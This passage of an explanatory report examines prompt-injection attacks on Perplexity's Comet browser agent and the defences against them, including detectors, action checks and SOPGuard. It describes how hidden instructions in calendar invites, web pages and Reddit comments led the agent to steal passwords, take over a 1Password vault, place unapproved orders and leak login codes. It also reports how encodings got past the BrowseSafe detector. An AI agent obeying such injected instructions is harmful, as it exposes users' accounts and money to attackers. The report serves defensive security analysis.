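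In one version of the test, Comet displayed a warning, but only after the data had been sent. In another, which ran entirely in the background, it gave no warning, so Srinivas's reassurance that users can step in means little in that case.

The other attack began with a similar invitation and used the password manager 1Password, which had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* explains that if the user was signed in, the Assistant could open their password vault, collect passwords and send them out. In a stronger version, the Assistant changed the account's master credentials, which let the attacker take over the whole vault. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

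Zenity reported the file attack on 22 October 2025. Zenity Labs' technical report, *PerplexedBrowser*, records that Perplexity acknowledged it on 4 December and issued a patch on 23 January 2026. Zenity found a way around the patch within four days. On 13 February, 114 days after its first report, Zenity confirmed that a second patch worked.

Perplexity handled this report much better than LayerX's. It reproduced the attack, rated it critical and changed Comet's code so that the agent could no longer open local files, regardless of a page's instructions. Zenity Labs praised that decision. The Decoder pointed out that the password vault was less secure, because some of its protections depended on settings that users had to change themselves.

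### Scams written for people

An agent can also fall for an ordinary scam with no hidden instructions. Guardio, which sells protection against online fraud, tested Comet on two such scams and one injection attack for its 2025 report *Scamlexity*.

For the first test, Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and, with Comet already on the site, told it to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the Assistant refused or asked the user to complete the purchase. In others it filled in the saved address and credit card details and placed the order without asking. Guardio does not say how many runs ended each way. The request was similar to Srinivas's own example of ordering a supplement from Amazon, except that the user was on a fake shop's site.

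In the second test, Comet handled an inbox containing a fake Wells Fargo bank message. It marked the message as a task, opened a real phishing page that had been online for several days, and encouraged the user to enter their login details. The agent made the scam more convincing because the user never saw the sender's suspicious address and reached the page through a tool they trusted.

In the injection test, Guardio used a fake message from a doctor's office to lead the Assistant to a page with a captcha. Hidden text on the page got the Assistant to click a button that downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a criminal could have used malware instead. The report does not mention a fix for any of the three problems.

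### Attacks on real users

Every theft described so far was a demonstration in which researchers attacked accounts they controlled or handed over details they had prepared. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that it was not aware of any attacks aimed at Comet users. That statement does not rule out such attacks, but the public evidence from these studies does not contradict it.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 public archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). After excluding tutorials and news articles about injections, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

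The largest group of these injections, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 instructed AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract private data, and nine of those targeted the AI system's own hidden instructions. Website operators had planted most of the archived injections on their own sites. Only 220 came from users posting on sites such as forums, the route Brave had demonstrated.

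Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often models followed the injected instructions. They gave 100 of the injections to 13 models, presented each page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text, while commercial models such as GPT followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway, much as Comet warned Zenity's test user too late.

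These rates do not show how easily someone could hijack Comet, because the models had no browser to control and most of the injections were crude messages to any AI that read them. Zenity had tested its attack on Comet itself, revising the invitation until it worked with many different user requests. A criminal could do the same with a free copy of the browser.

The survey could also have missed the attacks that matter most, because it searched public pages for known phrases, mainly in English. It would not have found instructions in a private inbox or calendar, or on a website that shows them only to AI agents. The numbers may also have grown since. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

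Even a successful theft might go unnoticed. The agent uses the victim's own browser and login, so many of its actions would look legitimate in the logs, as Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* points out in a summary for businesses.

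## Defences against prompt injection and what they cost

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four defences when they published Brave's Reddit attack. A browser should keep the user's instructions separate from the page's text, check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for, ask the user before taking sensitive actions, and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing.

Trail of Bits also recommends that developers separate instructions from outside content. It adds that they should give an agent only the permissions it needs and screen what the model reads as they would any other untrusted input. Its other two recommendations, mapping how data moves through the product and regularly testing it with attacks, help a company find weaknesses but do not themselves block an attack.

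In the Reddit attack, a hidden comment made the Assistant open the user's Perplexity account page, get a login code from Gmail, and return to Reddit to post the code. Each defence could have stopped the attack at a different step.

| Defence | Where it could have stopped the attack | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Marking page text as untrusted | When the model reads the comment | The model respects the marking |
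| Detecting malicious text | Before the comment reaches the model | The detector recognises the attack |
| Checking actions against the request | When the Assistant tries to open the account page | The checker sees that a summary does not need it |
| Asking the user | Before the Assistant posts the reply | The browser treats a Reddit reply as sensitive, and the user refuses |
| Separating agent browsing | When the Assistant opens Gmail | The agent cannot use the user's Gmail login |

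### Marking page text as untrusted

Marking requires few resources, but attackers can imitate the labels. One of Trail of Bits's pages contained a fake user message authorising the Assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site.

Even if a browser removes imitation labels, the model may still fail to follow the real ones. Chaikin and Sahib therefore advised treating anything the model produces after reading a page as potentially unsafe.

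### Perplexity's detector

A detector is a separate model that reads a page before the agent does and blocks it if it finds an attack. Perplexity published one in November 2025, and *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built. The researchers took 100,000 anonymised results that a working browser agent had received from its tools and used them to create 14,719 sample pages, some harmless and some containing one of 11 types of attack. They included harmless hidden fields and invisible labels, which are common on ordinary pages, because the detector could otherwise have learned to flag anything hidden. They trained an open model from the Qwen family on 11,039 of the samples and tested it on the other 3,680.

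In their design, the detector checks the raw result of every tool that could return outside text, including emails and calendar events. It splits long pages into pieces and blocks the whole page if any piece looks malicious. The agent then receives a short notice that leaves out the attacker's words, so it can change course and tell the user.

Perplexity's detector caught 84.1% of the attacks at a setting meant to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless pages. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gave the company's figure as a 91% detection rate. That is probably an F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and was 0.904 in the paper. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 and took more than 20 seconds per page, while Perplexity's detector took less than one second.

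The score fell to 0.788 when attacks appeared in parts of a page where the training data contained none. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks delivered through images, which Brave had used against Comet a month earlier.

The detector did worse in tests by outsiders. In *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) got 36% of their attempts past it, and encodings such as Pig Latin and the NATO alphabet worked especially well. They work for Lasso, which sells competing protection. They also counted an attempt as successful whenever the detector marked it safe, without checking whether an agent would decode the text and obey it.

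The academic test in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is harder to discount. The test ran the detector on 100 attack pages imitating each of five websites. The detector missed 41% to 64% of the attack pages, depending on the site (61% for Reddit), and flagged 7% to 39% of clean pages. A rival detector, WebSentinel, missed almost no attacks but flagged up to 44% of clean pages.

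Perplexity's researchers and their university colleagues published a successor, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. They collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites over the previous year, and kept 32,187 of them. They made two versions of each page, with and without the injection, so that a detector could not succeed by learning which topics or layouts attackers favour.

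The published scores imply that the new detector missed about 2% of attacks when it read a page's HTML, and 6% to 8% when it read screenshots or either of two other text formats. It raised false alarms on 1.35% to 7.4% of harmless pages. These figures are probably too favourable, because the training and test pages came from the same collection.

Chen and colleagues also ran seven AI models as agents without the detector. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. They then let an automated attacker make up to 64 attempts per task, rewriting the injection after each failure. Its success rate was 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something, rather than only corrupt an answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

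A model's ability to recognise an attack did not reliably protect it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged it when asked about it separately. That is a good reason to run detection as a separate step.

### Why a small miss rate matters

Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks and each attack is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attacks gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Perplexity's first detector missed 15.9% of attacks in the company's own test. At that rate, an attacker would need four attempts for about an even chance of getting at least one through.

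Real attempts are not independent, because a detector that flags a comment once will probably flag it again. But an attacker can exploit this consistency by testing different wordings in advance, and Perplexity released its first detector publicly. An attack that gets past the detector must still get the agent to follow its instructions, so these figures are not the probability of a theft.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If an agent reads 120 harmless pages during a recruiting job, a 1% false-alarm rate would block at least one of them about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a system that handles interruptions well could accept a rate of 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks. At those rates, several pages would be blocked during a long task.

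*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes attacks less likely but does not eliminate any type of attack, and that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Perplexity likewise called its detector, BrowseSafe, "one layer in a broader defence approach" in a statement quoted by TechDefused's *Perplexity launches BrowseSafe benchmark for safer AI browsing*.

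Other companies with browser agents are similarly cautious. OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering in a December 2025 statement that Iqbal (2026) quotes in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5. The company says it wants agents to handle high-value tasks without significant risk, which is a more modest aim than making attacks impossible.

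### Checking actions and asking the user

A browser can judge what the agent tries to do after reading a page, instead of judging the text. This looks easy in the Reddit case, because nobody needs to open an account page to summarise a thread. It is harder in one of Trail of Bits's attacks, where instructions on the page told the Assistant to collect the page's text in three pieces from the attacker's site. Fetching the rest of an article is a normal part of summarising it, but the first address redirected to Gmail. A checker would have to look at both the address the Assistant requested and where the browser ended up.

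Perplexity also relies on user confirmation. According to Evoke Security (2025), Comet asks the user to confirm important actions, such as sending an email, changing the calendar or placing an order, and notifies the user if it detects something suspicious. ICAI said the controls Perplexity added in November 2025 gave users more oversight of the Assistant and a clearer say in what it may do. Evoke's examples do not include posting on a forum, which is how Brave's attack got the login code out of the browser.

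Wang and colleagues tested Comet in 2026, after Perplexity had introduced these protections. They asked it to do a harmless task involving private information on one page and then write something on another page, where they had hidden a prompt injection. With each of three AI models, Comet copied the private information onto the second page in more than half of 150 runs. The pages were mostly imitations of real sites, but the researchers used the actual browser.

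Asking users to confirm more actions would catch more prompt injection attacks, but Srinivas wants an agent that rarely asks. His assurance that users can step in is least convincing for actions the agent takes without asking. If Comet asks about everything, though, people will probably start approving requests without reading them.

Perplexity's security team admitted that prompt injection is unsolved, while Srinivas's own security arguments to Heath and Goldman were about stored logins and damage to the user's machine.

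The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed AI agents, found that Comet had a high degree of autonomy and that Perplexity disclosed little about the browser's safety. Trail of Bits published its audit in February 2026, the same month the Index appeared, and filled part of that gap, but the audit described a version of Comet from April 2025. Perplexity's two detection papers give unusually full details of the detectors, but their main tests do not measure how often attacks succeed against Comet as a whole.

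### Separating the agent from the user's logins

Chaikin and Sahib asked why a browser needs access to someone's email to summarise Reddit discussions. If the agent had worked in a separate browser profile without logins, the Reddit attack would have failed when it reached Gmail. But an agent without logins also couldn't order from the user's Amazon account, and existing logins were a main reason Srinivas put the agent in the browser.

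A browser could instead grant access task by task. To summarize a page, for example, the agent would get access only to that page. This works well for narrow requests but poorly for the recruiting job, which needs the user's email, calendar and spreadsheet. Perplexity has applied the principle at least once, when it blocked the agent from local files after Zenity's report.

### A same-origin policy for agents

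Willison thought Brave's proposals were unlikely to work. His favourite example of a credible approach was CaMeL, a protective layer around a model, meant to keep the system secure even if an attacker controls the model. In two proposals from 2026, the protection also doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which extends the same-origin policy to data that an agent carries between sites. It works in four steps:

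1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the agent summarises or combines data, the result inherits the labels of the data it came from.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin.
4. If they differ, it pauses and shows the user both origins, and the agent continues only if the user approves.

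In the Reddit attack, SOPGuard should have paused before the Assistant posted the login code, because the code came from Gmail. It should have paused even earlier, before the Assistant typed the user's email address into a Perplexity login page. The attackers' instructions sent the Assistant to a version of that page with an extra dot at the end of the domain name, which a browser treats as a different site, so typing the address there would already have moved data between origins.

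The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and unauthorised transfers in their tests fell to zero. The browser completed about as many tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify and label which earlier data new text came from. Attacks designed to confuse this labelling succeeded only slightly more often, but it is still the weak point because weaker models make more mistakes.

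The zero also depends on how Wang and colleagues define a violation, which excludes any transfer the user approves. They measured completed tasks and running time, but not how often users would approve transfers they should refuse. Srinivas's recruiting task consists largely of moving data between LinkedIn, ZoomInfo, Google Sheets and Gmail. For 30 candidates, it could trigger dozens of warnings unless the browser remembered which pairs of sites the user had approved.

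SOPGuard checks the tools that type text into pages. In the Trail of Bits attack that collected a page in pieces, Comet sent the emails out by opening a web address that contained them. To stop that, a browser would have to apply the same check to web addresses.

### Limiting what each part of a page can do

Iqbal's INTACT, published in October 2026, notes that an agent usually reads a whole page at once, so text in an advertisement can direct it to any button. INTACT shows the model one element at a time, such as a link, a text field or a paragraph, and has the model judge whether the user's task needs it. Ordinary software then carries out the action only if that kind of element allows it. A paragraph outside a link or button cannot be clicked, so an instruction to click it has no effect.

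INTACT also asks the user before acting on an element that another company added to the page. Browsers do not reliably record who added an element. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that browsers attributed 58.7% of such elements to the site itself, because the other company's code had written them directly into the page. Chrome's agent hides embedded frames from unrelated sites, but that would not hide these elements.

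To see what a fooled agent could do, Iqbal told the model to obey injected instructions and tested it on 1,091 real pages. A conventional agent followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got through the planning stage, and these could only produce a request for the user's consent. A harmless task would have required no consent on 979 of the same pages.

With the protection, planning a task took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5 and cost about twice as much, though still less than a cent. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would reduce the time to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

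He estimates the loss of usefulness at 3.7% of tasks, the share where an AI judge approved only the conventional agent's plan. This may be too low, because the judge was undecided on about a third of the plans and nobody carried them out. The design also prevents the model from comparing values in different elements, so it can't find the cheapest flight on a page.

INTACT is not designed to stop Brave's attack. It covers one page at a time, while the attack moved between three sites. INTACT also trusts whatever a site's own servers deliver, including comments written by strangers. If an attacker put a link in a Reddit comment and got the model to treat clicking it as necessary for the task, INTACT would let the agent click it without asking the user.
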